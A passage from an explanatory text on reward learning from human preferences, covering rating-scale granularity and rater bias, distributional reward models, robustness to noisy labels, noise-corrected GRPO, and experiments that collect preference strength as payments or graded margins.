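To do any of this, a developer has to know which rater gave which label, and each rater has to judge several answers, including some that other raters also judged. The raters don't all need to judge the same answers if the overlaps form a chain. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, built such a chain to compare ten rating formats. One group of students used scales with 9 and 10 points, the next used 10 and 11, and so on up to a continuous slider. Reward-learning data usually have no such overlap, so a rater who rarely approves may be strict or may have seen poor answers. Assigning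 answers to raters at random helps, because each rater then sees answers of about the same average quality.

Knowing the thresholds doesn't solve the problem of disagreement. This model gives each answer a single quality for all raters, but the quality of B in the example above differs from rater to rater. When all raters have a threshold of 8, everyone who approves exactly one of the two answers approves B, so the model would rank B first even if it had every threshold right.

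### How many options do people use well?

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 options and one that ran from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

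| Options | Correlation between first and second test | Correlation with a rating of overall quality | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

The two-point scale was significantly less repeatable than scales with 6 to 10 options. The scales' correlations with overall quality did not differ significantly. People found the two-point scale quick to use but very poor for expressing what they felt.

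The two-point scale did better here than the loss formula might suggest, partly because Preston and Colman added up the five answers before correlating them with overall quality, and five yes-or-no answers have six possible totals. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with 200 respondents. Replacing three options with a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 on an 11-question test, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on a 61-question test. Extra questions make up for coarse options, and in reward learning, paying for more raters per answer could do the same.

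Later studies agree that very short scales lose precision, but they disagree on when adding options stops helping. For *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Leonard Simms and colleagues randomly assigned 1,358 students to personality questionnaires with 2 to 11 options or a slider. Precision was lower with 2 to 5 options and did not improve beyond 6. Yang and colleagues tested 3,434 Taiwanese pupils on their career interests and found that gains slowed between seven and eight options but continued beyond that. For interest in practical, hands-on careers, reliability was 0.63 with five options, 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with a slider. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies undervalued sliders because researchers grouped the slider positions into categories before analysing them. Their study included no scale with fewer than five options, so its evidence on binary judgments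 is indirect.

Simms and colleagues also found that the scores' relations to outside measures did not follow the pattern for precision. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of options had no systematic effect on such relations either, in samples of 893 and 1,213 people who filled in a personality questionnaire. With two or three options, however, more people got the highest or lowest possible score.

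Binary choices can also do as well as graded ratings. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, compared several ways of measuring how acceptable sentences sound. The two most reliable were graded ratings and a scale that the researchers inferred from choices between random pairs of sentences, using the Thurstone model. The two scales agreed closely. The pairwise method requires enough comparisons to place each sentence on the scale.

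### Habits that look like precision

Reliability measures whether people give the same answers again, which depends on their habits in using the scale as well as their opinions. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale today will probably avoid them next week. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job-satisfaction ratings, cites evidence that such habits account for up to 25% of the variation in scores and can inflate reliability. It also cites a finding that they accounted for more of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. Some of the extra reliability of long scales may therefore come from these habits.

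The middle option has a similar problem. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms explains that people also choose it when they are unsure, don't want to answer or want to finish quickly. He therefore favours an even number of options. He also doubts that people can distinguish as many levels as a slider offers.

Ratings can also cluster at one end of the scale. If 85% of customers give five stars, a five-star scale is little more than a two-point scale with its threshold between four and five. A customer who gives four stars for a good job may not know that the platform treats this as a bad mark.

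Raters' standards can also drift. A rater who has just read fifty poor answers may give an average answer an 8, then give the same answer a 6 a week later. Retests like Preston and Colman's would not detect a drift that all raters share, because subtracting two points from every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. The threshold for a thumbs-up can drift in the same way. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because the rater judges both answers at the same time.

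A developer can remove differences in rating style by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings. Langsford and colleagues used such an adjustment to estimate how much of the variation came from style. But the adjustment also removes real differences, for example when one rater saw better answers than another or cares more about them.

### A platform replaces stars with thumbs

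The best evidence for two-point scales comes from a study that Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed a platform in the United States and Canada where customers hire workers for jobs in their homes. The platform switched from five stars to thumbs up or down without announcing it. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data cover 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings.

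Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that 86.9% of ratings for white workers and 83.4% of those for non-white workers were top ratings. The platform paid workers with lower averages a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs, so this small difference left non-white workers with 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, 95.9% of ratings for white workers and 95.4% of those for non-white workers were positive. Among workers who joined after the switch, there was no racial gap in earnings for the same job.

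The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* describes the researchers' explanation that a customer with mild prejudices can take off a star and still feel that four stars is a good rating. To lower a rating on a thumbs up or down scale, the same customer would have to call a good job bad.

A change on one platform could coincide with other changes, so *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* also reports preregistered online experiments in which people rated equivalent work by workers of different races. On the five-star scale, people reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings. This bias was weaker when people rated with thumbs up or down, and also when they kept the five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

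That last result suggests that the question matters as well as the number of options. The platform changed both at once, because its new thumbs system asked whether the customer would use the worker again. A five-star scale with a clearer question might have achieved part of the improvement. The researchers also studied only male workers, and they call for tests in other settings.

The position of the threshold also accounts for some of the change. Under the star system, the gap in top ratings was 0.28 in log-odds. If perceived quality follows a logistic distribution and customers stay equally biased, this gap is the same at every threshold. With a rate of 95.9% for white workers, the rate for non-white workers would then be 94.7%. The difference would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 1.2 with no change in prejudice, because fewer customers are close to the threshold. The actual difference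 was 0.5 points, or 0.12 in log-odds, which suggests that customers also judged more fairly, although chance could explain part of this.

A coarse scale can therefore hide a small bias against work that is well above the threshold. This helped on a platform where pay depended on tiny differences between average ratings. It would help less in reward learning, where log-odds stretch small differences near 100%. A coarse scale also cannot hide a prejudice strong enough to turn a yes into a no. If customers forgive a mediocre job by a white worker but not by a non-white one, a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale turns a slight difference in feeling into opposite ratings.

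Even a small bias would show up in pairwise comparisons. When two workers do equally good work, a slight prejudice may decide which one the rater chooses.

The threshold that hides a small bias also hides small differences in quality. The researchers reply that most rating systems cannot measure such differences reliably. Where a platform needs more detail, they recommend asking several yes-or-no questions about well-defined criteria. Five such questions would distinguish six levels of quality, and a customer still could not lower any single answer slightly.

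## Training experiments with known noise and disagreement

Researchers can't use ordinary data to measure how far a learned reward is from the true utility of a chatbot's answer, because they can't observe that utility. In an experiment, they can choose the true utilities, add errors or disagreement to the labels, and measure the resulting error in the learned reward. Some experiments use a large existing reward model in place of human judges. They treat its scores, called gold rewards, as the true utilities and train a smaller reward model to recover them from binary judgments.

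### Excellent options that tie with poor ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 to check their theorem that reward learning follows the Borda count. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 always had utility a. An option of 0.8 or more had utility 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average utility was also a. They trained a reward model on comparisons between random options, where the winner was the option with the higher utility in that comparison.

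Average win rates predict the outcome. An option a below 0.8 beats every option below it, which is a share a of the total. It also beats the 20% of options above 0.8 whenever the coin makes them worthless. Its average win rate is therefore

a + 0.5 × 0.2 = a + 0.1

An option a above 0.8 is worth 2a half of the time, and then it also beats every option below it. The other half of the time it is worth 0, loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the remaining 20%. If a tie counts as half a win, its average win rate is

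0.5 × a + 0.5 × 0.1 = a/2 + 0.05

This lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the same range as for options with an average utility between 0.35 and 0.45. The options with the highest average utility therefore rank below those between 0.45 and 0.8. The trained reward model closely reproduced this pattern.

The majority is never wrong about a pair here. But each option above 0.8 ties with every option below 0.8, whether the lower one is worth 0.01 or 0.79, because the coin toss alone decides the vote.

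### Learning a range of utilities

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each answer and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve below z. Training adjusts μ and s to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A categorical version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility levels, so it can also represent an answer that half of the raters love and the other half hate.

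Votes can reveal the spread of an answer's utility because a wider spread makes the answer's win rate depend less on its opponent. Suppose three opponents have means of 0, 1 and 2, each with a spread of 1. An answer with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 beats them 76%, 50% and 24% of the time. With a spread of 5, it beats them 58%, 50% and 42% of the time.

In the experiment with numbers, options above 0.8 won half of their comparisons with ordinary options, regardless of how good the ordinary options were, and the model correctly gave the options above 0.8 wide distributions. But a win rate that barely depends on the opponent provides little information about an option's mean utility, so the method can identify an answer that raters disagree about without establishing its mean utility. The method also treats the utilities of the two answers as independent, although the same rater judges both.

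The researchers summarise a whole dataset with the explained-variance score r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the answers' means:

r² = variance of μ/(variance of μ + average of s²)

With the true utilities of the number experiment, r² is 0.34. The hidden coin toss accounts for the remaining two thirds of the variation.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

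The same researchers then looked for a known disagreement in real labels. Anthropic had published a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion a rater used.

The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical model had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models give different values for the same labels, a single r² means little, but r² clearly drops in both when the labels are mixed. The researchers knew the cause of the drop in advance, and r² alone can't identify it.

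They also scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

| Reward model | Labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Identifies the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
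|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's utility distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) s, this is μ − 2.33s. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 scores −2.7, while a safe refusal with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 scores −0.2 and ranks first.

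When answers were ranked by their mean scores, both distributional models favoured harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came entirely from the cautious score. But the cautious score can favour a less helpful answer when the disagreement isn't about harm. In the earlier tax example, a section for the self-employed greatly helped 40% of readers and slightly annoyed the rest. If everyone found the version without that section equally useful, the cautious score would favour that version, because the 1st percentile reflects only the annoyed readers. The experiment also didn't train a chatbot on cautious scores, so it doesn't show how one would behave.

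### Errors on close pairs

In the mixed dataset, the labels conflicted because raters had answered different questions. Labels can also be wrong because two answers are nearly equally good and a rater picks the worse one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that annotators make more mistakes the closer two answers are in true utility. Their goal for a reward model is order consistency, which requires that for any two answers A and B with different true utilities

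(r(A) − r(B))·(u(A) − u(B)) > 0

The learned reward r then ranks all answers in the same order as the true utility u, but the gaps between its rewards can be any size. Nobody can observe u, so the researchers maximise agreement with the annotators' labels instead. They prove that a reward model that nearly always agrees with nearly perfect labels will also mostly agree with the true order. This guarantee is loose, because even agreement with 99.5% of the labels only ensures that the model ranks about 70% of pairs correctly.

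Order consistency doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues also tried a plain classifier, which treats each answer as a separate example, learns to predict whether it "won" or "lost", and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Any standard classification method can be used, including those based on decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a network that processes both answers of a pair.

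The classifier does not estimate the probability that one particular answer beats another, so it does not recover the size of the reward gap. Suppose half of the answers are good and half are bad, with a utility gap of 4 between them. If opponents are chosen at random and choice sharpness is 1, a good answer wins 50% of its comparisons with other good answers and 98% of those with bad ones, or 74% on average. The log-odds of winning are 1.05 for good answers and −1.05 for bad ones, so the classifier learns a gap of 2.1, while a Bradley-Terry fit would learn 4. The classifier's gap would also change with a different mix of opponents.

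Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs. They drew answers from six language models (three models, each with and without additional training) and used gold reward models as annotators. An annotator picked the better answer with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the gap in gold reward. With β = 1, it mislabels 47.5% of pairs with a gap of 0.1, but only 4.7% of pairs with a gap of 3. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt and looked up the gold reward of its choice.

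The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier's performance fell less as errors increased, and with β = 1 it did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. This is surprising, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Modelling the annotators correctly apparently mattered less than learning reliably from limited data. However, picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order, so this test couldn't measure any harm from the classifier's distorted gaps between rewards.

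Sun and colleagues also had the annotators compare answers to different prompts. Utility differences between such answers tend to be larger, so fewer labels are wrong. If the utilities of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and β is 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If average utility also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, they label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. The learned rewards also improved, most when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Human raters may have no meaningful way to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and tax advice, although a gold reward model can easily score both.

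More data can compensate for errors of this kind. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) generated 300,000 comparisons with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, instead of always labelling the answer with the higher gold reward as the winner, changed 33.6% of them. The best achievable gold reward still rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. The good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, but doesn't rule out that noise lowered the reward. The researchers also used the gold reward to choose how many answers to select from, which a developer with human raters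 can't do.

The noise in both projects is symmetric around the true utility gap, so neither tests whether skewed noise causes reversals.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The Bradley-Terry loss grows without limit as a reward model moves further from a label, so a few wrong labels can have a strong influence. Nishimori and colleagues replace it with a symmetric loss, for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

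for some constant K, where z is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds 1.

Suppose a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. If z now stands for the gap according to the correct label, the average loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·K

As long as ε is below one half, this is the original loss times a positive number, plus a constant, so the same rewards minimise it as with correct labels. With the Bradley-Terry loss, balanced errors instead shrink the gaps between rewards.

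The result also covers one-sided errors that depend on an answer's position on the screen, but not errors that depend on the answer itself.

A symmetric loss preserves the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps. For a pair in which one answer has a win rate of p, the average sigmoid loss is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)·ℓ(z)

If p is above one half, this keeps falling as the gap grows, so the optimal gap is infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the optimal gap is infinite only when the vote is unanimous.

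With several answers, unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the sigmoid loss favours the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the earlier example where A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes but B has the higher Borda count, it would put A first, as would ranking by average utility. It would not help low-income students in the Pell Grant example, because most votes go to the answer without the grant. Nishimori and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the majority is right about every pair. They then prove that any reward that ranks the answers correctly leads to a better policy than the starting one, though not necessarily the best.

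They tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where each digit's value was its true reward and the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula. They also trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. A smaller OpenAI model then judged how often the chatbot's answers were more helpful than reference answers.

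| Labels flipped | Digit pairs ranked correctly, Bradley-Terry loss | Digit pairs ranked correctly, sigmoid loss | Chatbot win rate, DPO | Chatbot win rate, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The Bradley-Terry loss did badly on the digits even though balanced errors can't reverse the order when data are unlimited. The network probably memorised individual wrong labels, because it trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times. A bounded loss encourages this less because it limits the penalty for not fitting any one label. The chatbot trained on its data only once, and DPO lost less than 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong.

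All of these flips were random and balanced. The claim about one-sided errors rests on the proof. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators probably mislabel similar answers more often than different ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can try to correct for the errors directly. Nishimori and colleagues tested one such method, robust DPO, and gave it the exact share of flipped labels. In a second test, on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO had a win rate of 79.7%, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 79.6%.

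El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, report larger gains with rewards of 1 or 0 for single answers, which resemble thumbs signals. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, has a language model draft several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that get a reward of 1, and let m be the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that get 0. The observed reward is then f on average for wrong answers and 1 − m for correct ones, which one formula can express:

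average observed reward = f + (1 − f − m)·r

Solving for r gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f)/(1 − f − m)

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 1.6 and an observed 0 becomes −0.4. A correct answer then gets 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The correction makes the average reward right but makes individual rewards vary more.

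If the developer has the wrong estimates of f and m, the averages change as follows:

| Estimated f and m (true values 0.2 and 0.3) | Average for a correct answer | Average for a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | −1 | 4 | −5 |

The gap is the true value of 1 − f − m divided by its estimated value. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this gap affects training. Underestimating the total error rate shrinks the gap, and overestimating it widens the gap. The gap reverses only if the estimated rates add up to more than 1 while the true rates don't. El Mansouri and colleagues likewise prove that estimation errors enter their improvement guarantee as a scaling factor.

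This also raises doubts about what the correction achieves. The experiments use the same f and m for every prompt, so in Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group average, the correction multiplies every training signal by the same constant. If the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour stays the same, this has the same effect as raising the tilt strength κ. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the penalty, without knowing any error rates.

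One result fits this explanation. On grade-school maths problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 65.7% accuracy with perfect rewards. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, it reached 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it. Corrected noisy rewards can't contain more information than perfect ones, so something else must have helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, limiting overfitting. The stronger push towards high rewards may also have helped, and an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty would help test this.

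Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels the correction. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, accuracy was 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors and divide by that. This changes how much weight each prompt gets, and accuracy rose to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with perfect rewards.

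They also replaced the artificial errors with those of existing reward models. One, AceMath, had a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 39%, so its errors were strongly one-sided. The correction raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, where the error rates were 53% and 23%, the correction added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. To estimate these rates, the researchers needed problems with known solutions. They created wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so the false-positive rate for a chatbot's own mistakes may be different.

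Average error rates can also hide a type of wrong answer that the reward model usually accepts. Suppose it accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, but 80% of the wrong answers that sound confident. The corrected reward for confident wrong answers is then (0.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for correct answers. Training therefore favours confident mistakes even though both average error rates are exactly right.

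### Why random errors flatter a method

Such errors are feature-dependent noise, meaning the chance of a wrong label depends on what the rater is judging. Most tests of robust methods flip labels at random, which makes wrong labels easy to recognise. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, nine out of ten similar comparisons contradict each wrong label. A method can then discard or reverse any label that disagrees strongly with its current reward model.

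If the same number of errors instead all fall on one type of pair that makes up 15% of the data, two thirds of the labels for that type are wrong, and the reward model learns the wrong order with a gap of 0.69. The correct labels for that type then look like mistakes, and a method that reverses them would raise the overall error rate from 10% to 15%.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated robots that learn to walk or run from comparisons of short movement sequences. The researchers knew the true reward and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels according to various rules. The main method under test was RIME, which trusts labels close to its reward model's predictions and reverses those that contradict them strongly. These are RIME's average final scores over five runs, with higher scores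 being better:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker, 20% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong | Cheetah, 20% wrong | Cheetah, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 633 | 120 | 555 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 658 | 360 | 568 | 270 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in joint forces | 723 | 271 | 594 | 114 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 674 | 113 | 455 | 2 |
| Pairs with similar movements and nearly equal predicted rewards | 660 | 170 | 508 | 0 |

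With 10% of the labels wrong, feature-dependent errors did more damage than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and flipping rule. At higher error rates, the results varied by robot. For the walker, even errors designed to escape RIME's filter did less harm than random ones, with a score of 822 against 633 when 20% of the labels were wrong. Scores often differed by more than 100 points between runs, so many of the individual comparisons are uncertain.

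Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to filter out errors. RIME came first in 6% of the cases for the cheetah, 37% for the walker and 44% for a four-legged robot. They take this as evidence against RIME, but four equally good methods would each come first only 25% of the time. RIME therefore did very badly on the cheetah but better than an average method on the other two. SURF was often the worst method. It adds labels predicted by its own reward model, which may multiply existing errors.

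Random flips can also make a test too hard. They affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, so some labels mark a fallen robot as better than a walking one. Confusing two similar movements does less harm, because their true rewards are usually similar too. Li and colleagues saw this when a vision-language model, which interprets images, chose between pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, got 45.8% of the labels wrong, mostly for pictures that looked alike. The controller trained on its labels scored −201, while one trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The larger versions got only 7.0% and 0.8% wrong, but in single runs their labels produced worse controllers than equally frequent random errors did.

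## Experiments that collect preference strength

Cleaning up binary labels cannot restore preference strength, because nobody recorded it. Several research groups have therefore tried to collect it by asking raters to express it as a sum of money or on a graded scale, or by timing their choices.

### Two developers, one dataset

The theoretical case for collecting preference strength is Whitfill and Slocum's theorem that the winners of comparisons are not always enough to find the best available model. To prove it, suppose two chatbots answer every prompt identically except for a medical question, where the first is better, and a request for a poem, where the second is better. One developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the poem, so they want different chatbots. But they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons produce identical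 data. An algorithm that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same chatbot, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

More comparisons would not help, even from raters who never disagree or make mistakes. What is missing is how much a better poem is worth in terms of a better medical answer, and money can supply that exchange rate. Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm can find the best chatbot if it knows how much the developer would pay for every possible improvement, assuming that an extra dollar always has the same value to that person. The rewards come from minimising

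loss = (r(A) − r(B) − w)²

where w is the amount the person would pay to get answer A instead of B, with a minus sign if they prefer B. When several people price the same pair, the best-fitting reward gap is their average w. In the tax-rule example, 40% of raters would report 8 and 60% would report −2. The gap would be 2.0, which is the correct average, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit gave −0.11.

### Asking raters for a price

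Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of preference strength on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Raters picked the better answer and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they never had to pay. In a variant, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy, which the researchers measured by agreement.

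The payments contain information that binary labels lack. On held-out pairs, a model trained on payments predicted the payments with 55.9% less squared error than a DPO model trained on binary labels. Part of this advantage may come from using squared error as the measure, because a DPO model whose reward gaps were exactly twice the payments would get the relative strength of every preference right and still have a large squared error. The researchers matched the overall spread of the payments to that of Bradley-Terry rewards, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

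They then tested whether payments lead to the right choice between whole chatbots. To keep the choice manageable, they used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, raters named a winner and a payment, and then they chose the chatbot they preferred overall. Each method mixed the two chatbots in whatever proportion minimised its loss, and counted as correct if it gave more weight to the chatbot the rater preferred overall. In 401 trials, the payment method was correct 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

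The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. The payment method was correct in 91.7% of them and the other method in 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice is correct when a rater likes both chatbots equally, which apparently happened 12 times. In the other 36 trials, the payment method was right 32 times. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which tends to inflate an effect. Raters who have just priced three differences may also simply add up the prices to reach their overall verdict.

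For a more realistic test, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a simulation, a reward model provided the exact gap for each pair, and the model trained on these gaps achieved 50% more reward than one trained with DPO on the winners. It was already ahead after 2,000 training steps when DPO had taken more than 14,000, so strength labels could be worth several times the price of binary ones. But people cannot report exact gaps. With the human payments, the results were much closer:

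| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as the rater ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

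Training on payments made the model better at the pairs that matter most and worse at style, as the theory predicts. Claude's independent importance ratings are stronger evidence than the payment weights, because those weights favour a method trained on payments. Still, 51% is barely better than guessing. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they could come from very few examples. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a difference of 2.1 percentage points is about ten wins.

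The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. With a tenth of the penalty used for the table, the payment method ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With 2.5 times the table's penalty, both ranked 34.0% correctly, which is worse than chance. The payment method did at least as well as DPO at every setting, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

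Another problem is that the two methods differ in their loss as well as their data. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, while the payment method uses squared error. IPO also uses squared error, but with the same target for every pair, so comparing the payment method with IPO would have shown more clearly what the payments contributed.

### Can one person's dollars be added to another's?

Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments by citing a review that found no major difference between real and hypothetical ones. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, only the unit of measurement would change. Uneven exaggeration would be a bigger problem because it would distort the relative strength of preferences. For example, people might overstate what they would pay for safe medical advice because it sounds responsible, but be realistic about what they would pay for correct spelling.

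Comparing payments between people is harder, since a rich person may offer more money for a smaller benefit. The researchers therefore divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, so that everyone's payments have the same spread. This can bring back the reversal that payments were supposed to prevent. Suppose the self-employed raters in the tax-rule example report amounts four times as large as the others on every question, because the answers really do matter four times as much to them. Rescaling reduces their 8 to 2 while leaving the others at −2, and the average becomes

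0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4

The average without rescaling would be right in this case but wrong if the self-employed were merely richer. Researchers cannot tell from the payments alone which is true.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid this question in their theory by treating the developer's preferences as the target. In practice, five people supplied the labels, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared sample.

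### Three losses for the same reward gap

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a simpler scale. For each pair of answers, three to five annotators said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Ties were not an option. The researchers assigned these verdicts a strength m of 1, 2 or 3 and compared three losses:

plain loss = −ln σ(Δ)

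margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m·ln σ(Δ)

Here Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, encourages a larger Δ when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

The slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes a gap upwards. For a pair that already has a gap of 2, the slopes are:

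| Stated strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Better | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Much better | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

At a gap of 0, the margin loss gives a "much better" pair a gradient only 1.3 times as large as that of a "slightly better" pair (0.95 against 0.73). Under the scaled loss, the ratio is 3 at any gap. Much of the extra gradient from the margin loss therefore goes to widening gaps that already have the right sign, while the scaled loss also gives more weight to strong preferences that the model has not yet learned.

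The difference is even clearer when raters disagree. Suppose 60% find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The average stated strength is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of B. The plain loss fits a gap of +0.41 and the margin loss +0.40, so the margins change almost nothing. Under the scaled loss, the best gap is

Δ = ln[p·m(A)/((1 − p)·m(B))]

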